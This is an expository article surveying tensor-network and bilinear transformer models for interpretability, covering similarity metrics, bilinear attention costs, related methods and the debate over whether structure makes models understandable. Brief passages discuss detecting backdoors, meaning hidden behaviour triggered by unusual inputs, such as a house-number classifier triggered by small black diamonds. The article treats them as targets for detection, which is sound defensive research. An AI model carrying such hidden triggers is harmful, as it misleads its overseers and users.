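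The general definition by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues includes an adjustable metric, which determines how much each direction in the space of tensors counts. One could, for example, start the calculation with a table of how real inputs vary together instead of the identity matrix, which would reduce the influence of unrealistic inputs. However, such a table records only pairwise relationships and can't be used to distinguish a sentence from a shuffled list of its words.

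Using real data would also weaken the method's main advantage. A backdoor responds to inputs that are absent from normal data, so a metric based on normal data could give them little or no weight. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that claims about a network's mechanisms should hold beyond the training distribution, which is a reason to count unusual inputs. The best metric therefore depends on whether the goal is to find hidden behaviour or to compare how two models handle ordinary text.

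Whichever metric is used, the score shows that two networks differ, and slices can show which outputs are affected, but a person still has to find out what the difference is. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their work demonstrates how to detect changes more thoroughly than how to find the components responsible. Nobody yet knows what changed in the language model at the transitions.

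## Language models built as tensor networks

The language model that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues followed through training has only 2.9 million parameters. Fewer than 0.8 million of these are in its two attention layers, and the rest convert tokens to vectors and back. Unlike a standard transformer, it has no feed-forward layers. Researchers have trained much larger models of this kind to find out how well they predict text, but have found them harder to interpret than to train.

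### Making a transformer polynomial

A transformer represents each token of a text as a vector and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward layers transform each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to its input, and a polynomial model can do the same.

The feed-forward layer is the easier one to convert. Many current models use SwiGLU, which computes

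D(swish(Lx) ⊙ Rx), with swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z))

Removing the swish leaves a bilinear layer with the same three matrices.

In attention, token i has a query vector qᵢ, and each token j that it can draw on has a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. Each of these is a linear function of its token's vector. The score for the pair is the inner product qᵢ·kⱼ. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The output for token i is the weighted average of the value vectors.

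Bilinear attention has two sets of queries and keys, and multiplies their scores:

wᵢⱼ = (qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ)

The output for token i is the sum of wᵢⱼvⱼ over j. Each term contains two queries, two keys and one value, so the layer is a polynomial of degree 5.

Softmax makes each token's weight depend on the other tokens' scores. If the scores for three tokens are 1, 2 and 3, softmax gives them weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Lowering the third score to 2 raises the other two weights to 0.16 and 0.42, although the scores for those tokens haven't changed. A bilinear weight depends only on tokens i and j, and it can be negative.

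### What remains outside the tensor form

RMSNorm, the usual normalisation in transformers, divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, so it isn't a polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead rescale only once, at the end, dividing the whole sequence by one number computed from the first token's vector. This rescaling changes how confident the predictions are but not which next token ranks highest.

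Logan Riggs, a senior author on that work, keeps RMSNorm in larger models and regards it as compatible with tensor networks. RMSNorm's rescaling does little harm in a single bilinear layer without a constant input, because doubling the input multiplies every output by four and leaves their proportions unchanged. The rescaling matters more in a full transformer, where it affects the size of a layer's output relative to the vector it is added to.

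Riggs also normalises the queries and keys, and acknowledges that this part is not a tensor network. Mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, are not tensor networks either. Riggs expects most of the analytical benefits to remain despite such exceptions, but exact results about the whole network, such as tensor similarity, no longer apply without changes.

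### Training results

Feed-forward layers that multiply two linear maps were first proposed to improve performance. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compared several of these gated layers in models trained to fill in deleted stretches of web text. SwiGLU and GEGLU, which differ only in their activation, predicted the text best. Pearce and colleagues point out that the bilinear version also did better than an ordinary ReLU layer in this comparison. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) confirmed the advantage of gated layers, with a final loss of 1.806 for SwiGLU and 1.865 for the standard transformer of the same size.

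Pearce and colleagues measured how leaving out the activation affects the loss in models with about 30 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. With the same amount of data, the loss was 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU. The SwiGLU model needed 6% less training to match the bilinear model's final loss. With the same training time, the difference shrank to 0.001 because the bilinear layers ran faster. Better software for SwiGLU could widen the gap again.

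Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. Its activation can be written as z·sigmoid(βz), with β = 1 in the original. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the activation becomes linear and the layer bilinear. They lowered β gradually over 120 million tokens of further training, then trained for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than in a copy that kept its activation, which means about 5% higher perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion used about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training.

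All of these models kept softmax attention. In 2026, Riggs tested replacing it as well, training four models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear layers with softmax or bilinear attention. Riggs measured how much data each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0, at which the correct next token has a typical probability of about 5%. Bilinear layers did essentially as well as SwiGLU, while bilinear attention needed slightly more data than softmax. The full tensor version, with both bilinear layers and bilinear attention, needed about 4% more data than the standard model.

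The 4% is uncertain for several reasons. Bilinear attention has twice as many query and key matrices, which gave these models about 10% more parameters. For a fairer comparison, Riggs also tested differential attention, another design with two sets of queries and keys, but it did so badly that a programming error or poor settings may have been responsible. Softmax attention also ran much faster because it used specialised software, and Riggs adjusted for this by assuming that both kinds take the same time per step. Riggs trained only one model per combination, so we don't know how much the results vary between runs.

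Riggs estimates that tensor attention is somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention. In earlier experiments with models about the size of GPT-2 small, the tensor versions did much worse. Riggs doubts that this larger gap shows tensor models improving with scale, because the training code had been tuned for softmax models of exactly that size. Settling the question would require scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models and data grow, and Riggs has not measured them. If tensor models scaled 50% worse, Riggs would not expect anyone to use them as frontier models.

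### The cost and capacity of bilinear attention

Bilinear attention has one clear computational advantage, for long texts. The product of two inner products is itself an inner product of longer vectors:

(qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ) = (qᵢ ⊗ q′ᵢ)·(kⱼ ⊗ k′ⱼ)

Here q ⊗ q′ lists every product of an entry of q with an entry of q′. If the original vectors have d entries, the product vectors have d². The model can therefore keep a running sum of (kⱼ ⊗ k′ⱼ)vⱼᵀ over all tokens so far, stored as a table with d² rows and d columns. It multiplies this table by qᵢ ⊗ q′ᵢ to get the output for token i, without going back to the individual earlier tokens.

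Updating and reading this table takes on the order of d³ steps per token, however long the text is. Softmax attention compares each new token with all n earlier ones, which takes on the order of n·d steps. Bilinear attention therefore needs fewer steps once n exceeds d². For a typical d of 128, this happens at 16,384 tokens (Riggs gives 1,600 at one point, which is a slip). At a million tokens, bilinear attention needs about 61 times fewer steps. In the small model by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, d is 32 and texts have at most 512 tokens, so computing the attention weights directly takes fewer steps.

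The table that saves computation also limits what attention can do. If the text is split at any point, the attention weights between the two parts form a matrix, with later tokens as rows and earlier tokens as columns. For one head of bilinear attention, the rank of this matrix is at most d², while softmax can produce a matrix of full rank. A bond dimension limits a chain in the same way. Suppose a head has to copy a passage of 20,000 tokens by giving each token in the copy a weight of 1 on its original and 0 on all others. These weights form an identity matrix of rank 20,000, but a bilinear head with d = 128 can only reach rank 16,384. Several heads could share the copying, and most text doesn't require such exact weights.

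Riggs also observes that bilinear attention spreads its weights over more tokens than softmax does. This may suit some tasks, such as board games, but each output then has more contributions to explain.

### Larger polynomial models for encrypted data

The largest polynomial language models come from cryptography research. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it can't read, but the common schemes allow only addition and multiplication. *PowerSoftmax* (Zimerman, Adir and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses polynomial transformers, with up to 1.4 billion parameters and 32 layers, more than ten times the size of earlier ones. It reports reasoning and in-context learning comparable to standard transformers of the same size.

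Their attention replaces the exponential in softmax with an even power p, so the weight of score xⱼ is xⱼᵖ/Σxᵢᵖ. For scores of 1, 2 and 3 and p = 2, the weights are 0.07, 0.29 and 0.64, close to those of softmax. But because p is even, a score of −3 would get the same weight as a score of 3. For p = 2, bilinear attention computes the same numerator if its two sets of queries and keys are identical.

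That leaves the division, which the researchers approximate after training by repeated multiplication. With e = 1 − x, for example,

1/x = (1 + e)(1 + e²)(1 + e⁴)(1 + e⁸)…

for x between 0 and 2. At x = 0.5, four factors give 1.99997 instead of 2. At x = 0.01 they give only about 15 instead of 100, so Zimerman and colleagues add a constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero. They also train the model to keep the inputs of every such step within a narrow range, then replace the activations and the normalisation with polynomials too.

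This shows that a model with more than a billion parameters can have polynomial form, but it is weaker evidence that such models can be interpretable. The approximations add many multiplications to each layer and are accurate only within the ranges the model was trained to use. Tensor similarity averages over all Gaussian inputs, many of which would fall outside these ranges, so it could mostly measure the approximations' errors.

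### Tensor descriptions of ordinary transformers

Another approach uses tensors to describe an unmodified transformer. Tarasov and colleagues count only a few very recent works that analyse language models through their multilinear structure.

*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) describes everything an ordinary transformer does to one particular input as a single linear map. Once the input is known, the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation are fixed numbers, and applying an activation φ to z becomes multiplying z by the number φ(z)/z. Multiplying all the layers together gives a tensor with four indices, which relates every entry of every input token's vector to every entry of every output token's. For 128 tokens and vectors of 768 entries, the tensor has nearly 10 billion entries, so Atad and colleagues usually reduce it to one number per pair of tokens.

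They tested these scores by masking the highest-scoring tokens first and measuring how much the model's final representation changed. In an image model, the better version of their method scored above 0.82, and all the older ways of combining attention weights scored below 0.6. It also did best on BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. For models that predict the next token, the results were less clear, although the method always came first or second.

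In a second experiment, they averaged the tensors from three examples of a relation, such as the one between a profession and its workplace, and applied the result to new examples. This matched the model's own answers more often than an earlier linear method did on most relations, but on some, neither method was much better than guessing. Memory requirements limited the experiments to models of about a billion parameters.

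The description is exact only for the input it was computed from. Atad and colleagues prove a bound on its error for nearby inputs, but the bound is the size of the model's actual change plus another term. Predicting no change at all would have a smaller guaranteed error, so the bound doesn't show that the tensor predicts the effect of changes. The description also depends on what is held fixed. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the product x₁x₂ can be written as 2·x₂, which gives all the credit to x₂, or as 3·x₁, which gives it all to x₁. TensorLens holds the attention weights fixed, so a token gets credit for the information it passes on but not for its influence on those weights.

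*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) extends sparse autoencoders by multiplying features together. An ordinary sparse autoencoder only adds its features. It can represent "Starbucks" as "star" plus "coffee", but a text that just mentions both gets the same representation, unless the autoencoder has a separate feature for the brand. PolySAE adds terms for pairs and triples of features, which contribute only when all the features in them are active.

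A separate direction for every pair would take far too many parameters. PolySAE therefore squares a small number of weighted sums of the features (64, for instance), much like the terms in the eigendecomposition of a bilinear layer. This adds only 3% to the parameter count for GPT-2 small. Across four language models with up to about 2 billion parameters, classifiers that predict properties of the text from the features improved by about 8% on average, while the reconstruction error stayed about the same.

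The strength of a learned interaction between two features had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often they occur together, which suggests that the products represent more than frequent word pairs. Adding the interaction directions to the models' activations also steered their output towards the combined meaning. But like other autoencoders, PolySAE describes a model's activations and does not explain how the model's weights produced them.

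### Reading the weights of a tensor transformer

Researchers should in principle be able to trace that in a tensor transformer too. Riggs tried this on an artificial language in the project proposal *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages* (2026). Some of the language's rules concern neighbouring words. After "alice", for example, the next word is "sees" in 70% of cases, "helps" in 20% and "finds" in 10%. Four other rules skip over words. In one of them, "beach" followed a little later by "big" leads to "at".

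Riggs trained a model with two attention layers on this language. Multiplying the matrix that turns words into vectors by the one that turns vectors into predictions gives a table of how strongly each word directly promotes each possible next word. This table shows the rules for neighbouring words. A similar table for the queries and keys shows two of the four skipping rules as positive entries. The other two appear as negative entries because the model multiplies them by a second negative number when it passes on the value. Someone who looked only at the negative entries would conclude that the model suppresses the words it promotes.

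This is an easy test because Riggs knew the rules in advance. Researchers can compute similar tables for ordinary transformers without feed-forward layers, although in those models softmax makes the effect of each pair depend on the rest of the text.

Larger models are much harder to interpret. An attention layer of degree 5 followed by a bilinear layer of degree 2 gives a polynomial of degree 10, and twelve such pairs, as many as in GPT-2 small, give degree 10¹². Shared weights keep the network small, but the polynomial has too many terms to inspect one by one. Riggs reports being unable so far to interpret even a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, and also finds language tasks and toy algorithms very difficult. Pearce and colleagues found the most detailed language circuit from bilinear weights, a negation circuit, but it covers one feature in one layer and relies on sparse autoencoders.

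Riggs attributes the difficulty to missing concepts. Tensor networks let researchers calculate almost any quantity they can define, but they do not yet know how to define a feature, a circuit or the simplicity of an explanation.

### The case for specialised models

Riggs thinks tensor networks can be worthwhile without replacing frontier models. Unreliable models are acceptable where mistakes do little harm and are easy to detect, as with mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Banks, power grids and hospitals need more reliability, and often only for a narrow task. Medical imaging networks have roughly 10 to 150 million parameters, so Riggs argues that a model could be ten times less efficient to train and still sell if people could fully understand and debug it.

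Such models could also give regulators a standard to require. Riggs gives the example of mammography in the United States, where a professional body introduced voluntary accreditation in 1987. Only half of the providers applied, and only half of those passed. Congress made accreditation compulsory in 1992, by which time a workable standard existed.

The argument depends on solving interpretability first, and Riggs admits that training models to be easier to interpret could reduce their performance further. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue more modestly that tensor models would be useful for testing interpretability methods even if they never match standard models, because researchers can calculate exactly what a tensor model does.

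Riggs gives tensor networks a 40% chance of solving the full problem of interpretability. This is a personal judgement, given without a calculation, about a field with perhaps four or five full-time researchers. Some readers of the training results have suggested scaling the models up further, but Riggs would rather interpret the existing ones first.

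## Does structure make a model understandable?

Riggs can calculate almost any quantity in a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, but still cannot explain how the model works. Yet advocates often present tensor networks as inherently transparent. In *Tensor network for interpretable and efficient quantum-inspired machine learning*, the physicists Ran and Su (2023) call them a "white-box" tool, in contrast to deep neural networks, whose strong nonlinearity makes a rigorous mathematical understanding unlikely.

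Ran and Su argue that tensor-network models can be at least as interpretable as classical probabilistic models. They define interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. Their reasons come from quantum theory. Born's rule turns a tensor network's output into probabilities, area laws indicate which functions a network of a given shape can represent, and entropies measure how strongly each feature depends on the rest.

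Getting from the algebra to that definition takes four steps:

1. The model is multilinear.
2. Stated questions about it therefore have exact answers.
3. It also has canonical parts, which do not depend on arbitrary choices of parameters.
4. People can therefore understand it.

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), who advocate structured models, argue in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* that explicit structure is a basis for interpretability but does not guarantee it. They describe a model as a diagram of boxes and wires, and an interpretation as a separate mapping from the diagram to human concepts. For example, an interpretation might assign the concept of brightness to one wire, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright. One can draw any neural network as such a diagram, with a box for every neuron, and still not know what the neurons do.

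They also distinguish two reasons why a model may be hard to understand. Outsiders may not know which function it computes, or they may know the function but find it too complicated to understand. A white box, meaning a model whose function is known, can therefore still be opaque, and any neural network with published weights is a white box in this sense. Ran and Su themselves write that a systematic framework for interpretability based on quantum physics will take much more work.

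### Every function of bits is multilinear

A multilinear function is linear in the features of each variable when the others are fixed. Every function of binary inputs has this form. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) is 1 if all three bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, so it equals x₁x₂x₃. Likewise, max(0, x₁ − x₂) equals x₁ − x₁x₂. A neural network with 196 binary inputs is therefore also a multilinear polynomial, with up to 2¹⁹⁶ coefficients.

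Multilinearity alone thus gives tensor networks no advantage on such inputs. A chain or tree is easier to analyse because its small bonds and lack of loops make it possible to compute with the polynomial without writing it out.

Several models that researchers call tensor networks are not multilinear in their inputs. A stack of bilinear layers is multilinear only if one treats the copies of its input as separate variables, and a transformer with RMSNorm is not a polynomial. Ran and Su say that the nonlinear step from data to features does not, in principle, harm interpretability. This is plausible for the cosine and sine of one pixel's grey value, which anyone can plot, but less plausible for features that mix many inputs before the tensor network receives them.

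### Exact answers and their cost

How much computation an exact answer takes depends on the network's shape and bond dimension. Doubling every bond dimension multiplies the work of computing a chain's squared length by about 8. For a tree whose tensors have three bonds each, the factor is about 16. Square grids usually require approximations. *Entanglement and tensor network states* reports that the work for the best scheme known in 2013 grew as the eighth power of the bond dimension, so doubling the dimension multiplies the work by 256.

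The work needed to contract a grid exactly also grows exponentially with its side. Computing the squared length is harder still, because it requires stacking two copies of the grid, which turns each two-valued bond into a four-valued one. For a 28×28 grid, the size of an MNIST image, this requires an intermediate tensor with about 4²⁸, or 7 × 10¹⁶, entries.

A cleverer order of contraction is unlikely to help in general. Schuch, Wolf and colleagues, in *The computational complexity of PEPS*, prove that contracting square grids is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even if every bond has only two values. (PEPS, or projected entangled pair states, is the physicists' name for such grids.)

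In their proof, Schuch and colleagues use a quantum circuit that combines all possible inputs of a yes-or-no function in one quantum state and records the answer for each. They translate this circuit into a grid of tensors. A single average computed from the grid gives the share of inputs with the answer "yes", and therefore the number of solutions.

Even approximating these averages is hard, because it is as hard as approximating the counts. *Nonstabilizerness of quantum tensor network states is intractable in two dimensions* (2026) cites a proof that contraction is hard for average grids as well as the worst ones if the relative error must be small. However, Schuch and colleagues call the grids in their proof quite artificial, and their theorem does not show whether training an image classifier would produce grids that are equally hard.

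Even a chain lets us answer only some questions efficiently. Suppose a score is the number of constraints, out of m, that an input satisfies, where each constraint involves three yes-or-no variables and rules out one of their eight combinations. The score equals m minus a sum of product terms, one for each constraint, that are 1 if the input violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. A chain with bond dimension m + 1 can therefore represent the score. One pass along the chain computes the average score over random inputs, which is 7m/8.

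The highest score is m only if some input satisfies all the constraints at once. Finding out whether such an input exists is a famous problem with no known efficient general method. We can therefore compute a chain's average output exactly and quickly, but we may not be able to do the same for its worst case, which is often what matters for safety.

### The same function in different parts

The claim about canonical parts is correct for chains and trees, apart from the signs of features and ties between singular values. But a canonical form follows a mathematical convention, usually that features are orthogonal and ranked by singular value, which doesn't take into account what the features mean.

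Suppose someone builds a score p³ + q³ from two detectors, p = x and q = (3x + 4y)/5. The coefficients form a tensor with three indices. The canonical polyadic decomposition, a sum of product terms, recovers p and q, and in this case they are unique up to order and scale. A singular value decomposition at any of the indices instead gives two orthogonal features,

s = (2x + y)/√5 and t = (x − 2y)/√5

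In terms of these features, the same score is (16s³ + 12st²)/(5√5).

A third format, the Tucker decomposition, stores one matrix per index and a small core tensor that records how the features combine. If the matrices come from singular value decompositions, their features are again s and t. Otherwise the matrices and core are not unique, because rotating the matrices and undoing the rotation in the core leaves the full tensor unchanged.

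All these descriptions are exact, so the algebra doesn't determine which pair is more meaningful. A person who thinks in terms of p and q will find s and t confusing, because each mixes the two detectors, while someone used to s and t would find p and q confusing.

The singular values, about 1.48 for s and 0.51 for t, do not settle the question either. They show that s accounts for more of the tensor's size, but Valverde and colleagues point out that the directions with the most variance are not necessarily those that matter for the task. When singular values are nearly equal, as in the classifier that Martyn and colleagues made by adding up training images, a small change in the data can change the canonical features substantially.

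Gauderis and colleagues therefore require an explanation of each part to be detailed enough to reconstruct what the part computes, within a stated error. This excludes labels alone and descriptions that are true but uninformative, such as "a mathematical function". They also cite a finding that any explanation can be matched to any decomposition unless one assumes that a network represents concepts linearly. Without that assumption, a match is no evidence that the explanation is right.

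### A linear model with a million inputs

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. It is also a chain with bond dimension 2 that carries the running sum and the constant 1. It is multilinear, its averages are easy to compute, and its weights are unique.

With a million inputs, these properties do not make the model understandable. Reading its weights at one per second would take eleven and a half days. If the inputs are independent and equally variable and the weights have similar magnitudes, the thousand largest weights account for only about 0.1% of the variation in the output, so nobody could predict what the model will do from a short list of weights. Someone who knew everything about the model's algebra could still explain a decision only as a sum of a million terms.

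Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes several meanings of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. The three-variable function f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ is simulatable, but Stoudenmire and Schwab's digit classifier with bond dimension 120 is not. Carrying its vector along the chain takes about 14,400 multiplications per pixel, or 2.8 million per image. A person doing one multiplication every ten seconds would need almost eleven months without a break.

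Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for every input, parameter and calculation. Gauge freedom rules this out for the raw entries of a chain, and a canonical form helps only if people can also say what the canonical features mean. A chain built on anonymous or heavily processed inputs fails whatever its structure. Lipton warns that even the weights of a small linear model can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and the risk of flu can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune deficiency.

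Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution. Training a whole tensor chain on examples has no such general guarantee, so in this respect chains are closer to neural networks than to linear models.

Lipton concludes that large linear models, long rule lists and deep decision trees can all be less transparent than a compact neural network. Tull and colleagues, by contrast, consider even a huge rule-based model interpretable if every variable and rule has a clear meaning, although people may need software to trace its decisions. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but size matters under Ran and Su's definition of interpretability, which is based on what a human can understand.

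### How depth multiplies the terms

In deep polynomial models, the number of terms grows much faster than the number of parameters. The table gives both numbers for a stack of bilinear layers with 100 inputs, width 100 and a constant 1 at every layer. The terms are the different products that can appear in the output, and the parameters are the entries of the two matrices in each layer.

| Layers | Highest degree | Possible terms | Parameters |
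| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 5,151 | 20,200 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.6 million | 40,400 |
| 3 | 8 | 352 billion | 60,600 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 80,800 |

With four layers, each parameter influences an enormous number of coefficients, and each coefficient depends on parameters in several layers, so nobody can learn what the network does by multiplying out its brackets.

A function with a large number of terms can still be understandable. The polynomial (1 + x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀)¹⁶ contains all 1.7 × 10¹⁹ terms, yet it fits on one line. Understanding a deep polynomial network therefore depends on whether a short description exists and whether people can find it.

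Gauderis and colleagues connect short descriptions to human understanding through a conjecture they call the weak principle of explanatory optimism. It is roughly that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system that has some form of explanatory knowledge. If this is true, compressing a model that performs well should isolate mechanisms people can understand. Their theorems do not assume the conjecture.

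Tull and colleagues are more sceptical, and see no reason why a model trained only to do a task well should use the same concepts as people. Some training methods, such as dropout, also make this less likely by encouraging a network to spread information over many units instead of storing a concept in one place. People can recognise strokes and digits in the patterns in small image classifiers, which gives the conjecture some support. Riggs's experience with language is evidence against it, although better methods could still change that.

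### Rudin's case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against building an opaque model and explaining it afterwards. Such an explanation is usually a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation could replace the original, so in practice the explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If it is right 90% of the time, someone relying on it cannot tell whether a given case is in the other 10%.

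This supports one claim for tensor networks, which is that marginal probabilities and exact Shapley values computed from a chain describe the model itself rather than an imitation of it. Rebuilding a neural network as a chain does not give the network this advantage, because the results then describe an imitation of the network.

Rudin also objects that an explanation can show which inputs mattered without showing how the model used them. A saliency map, for instance, marks the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Rudin would call many such methods summaries of predictions rather than explanations. Shapley values and entropies have the same limitation even when they are exact, because a ranking of inputs does not describe how the model combines them.

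A tensor network does not automatically count as interpretable by Rudin's standard. That standard requires a model's form to be useful to someone or to follow knowledge of the subject, such as that a risk can only rise with a certain measurement. For tabular data, Rudin often recommends sparse models, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Limiting the bond dimension instead restricts the rank across each cut, which rarely corresponds to anything a doctor or judge knows, and a bond of dimension 120 carries far more than seven numbers.

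Rudin also points out that simple models are often about as accurate as neural networks on tabular data with meaningful features. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin reports that three short rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate. Advocates of using a chain for medical records or credit decisions should therefore compare it with a short rule list or a small regression, as well as with a neural network.

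The label "white-box" could have legal consequences. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats Rudin's proposal to forbid black boxes for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, unless the user can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. Under such a rule, regulators would have to decide whether a tensor network is a black box.

### No standard measure

In their April 2026 review, Valverde and colleagues are optimistic about tensor networks and consider interpretability one of their provable advantages. But they find that the literature has no standard metrics or protocols for measuring how interpretable these models are, and little validation on complex models in real use. They add that the guarantees from gauge freedom apply to models built as tensor networks from the start, but not necessarily to neural networks converted into tensor networks, a difference they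 think researchers often overlook.

Existing experiments mostly test models rather than people. Felser and colleagues, for example, checked their analyses against the behaviour of their classifiers, as did Pearce and colleagues. Neither group compared people using a tensor network with people using an ordinary network explained after training, and the review's discussion of explainability mentions no such comparison.

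Such a comparison is feasible. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites extensive experiments with people on other interpretable models and on explanations of black boxes, some with counterintuitive results. For tensor networks, researchers could train a chain and a neural network to the same accuracy, give one group of people the chain's canonical features and another group standard explanations of the neural network, and ask both to predict the models' answers to new cases. Giving a third group a short rule list would test Rudin's alternative.

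### Exact questions for an auditor

Advocates can reply that exact answers are useful even if nobody understands the whole model. An auditor may only need to know whether a loan model ever uses an applicant's sex. Tull and colleagues describe no-influence arguments, which prove that an input cannot affect an output by showing that no path in the diagram connects them. In a chain, every input is connected to the output, so the diagram alone cannot rule out any input's influence, but an auditor can determine from the weights whether the output depends on sex.

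To test a binary feature, the auditor replaces its factor with the difference between the factor's values at 1 and 0. The new chain gives the change in the score for every combination of the other features. In f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, the factor [x₁, 1] becomes [1, 0], and the result is x₂, so x₁ matters only when x₂ is 1. If the squared length of the new chain is zero, changing the feature never changes the score. With 100 binary features and a bond dimension of 10, this check takes on the order of 200,000 steps and covers about 6 × 10²⁹ combinations of the other features.

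A trained model will rarely give exactly zero, but the calculation still gives the average squared effect. If that average is 0.000001, at most 1% of all combinations can change the score by more than 0.01. The auditor would not know how large the effects are within that 1%, and finding the largest effect can be infeasible.

The auditor can also measure how good an explanation is. Gauderis and colleagues cite a proposal by Madsen and colleagues for models that allow efficient checks of whether an explanation is faithful. Chains suit such checks if the explanation is also a small chain, such as a short decision tree. Suppose someone claims that f equals x₂. If the inputs are fair coin flips, the mean squared error is exactly ¼, half the variance of f. Fixing x₁ and x₃ at 1 raises the error to ½, which shows where the explanation fails. For an ordinary network, the auditor usually has to estimate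 these errors from samples.

These answers describe the model and aren't enough to draw conclusions about the world. Tull and colleagues give the example of a model that perfectly predicts a person's risk of a stroke from age, profession, exercise and body mass index. Knowing that the model depends on one of these features isn't enough to tell whether changing that feature would lower the risk, because other features may change with it. Exercising more, for example, may also change body mass. A loan model that provably doesn't use sex can still disadvantage women through other features correlated with sex.

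The auditor also needs access to the tensors and has to know what to ask. Someone who didn't know about the backdoor in the house-number classifier, for example, would have had no reason to ask about small black diamonds.
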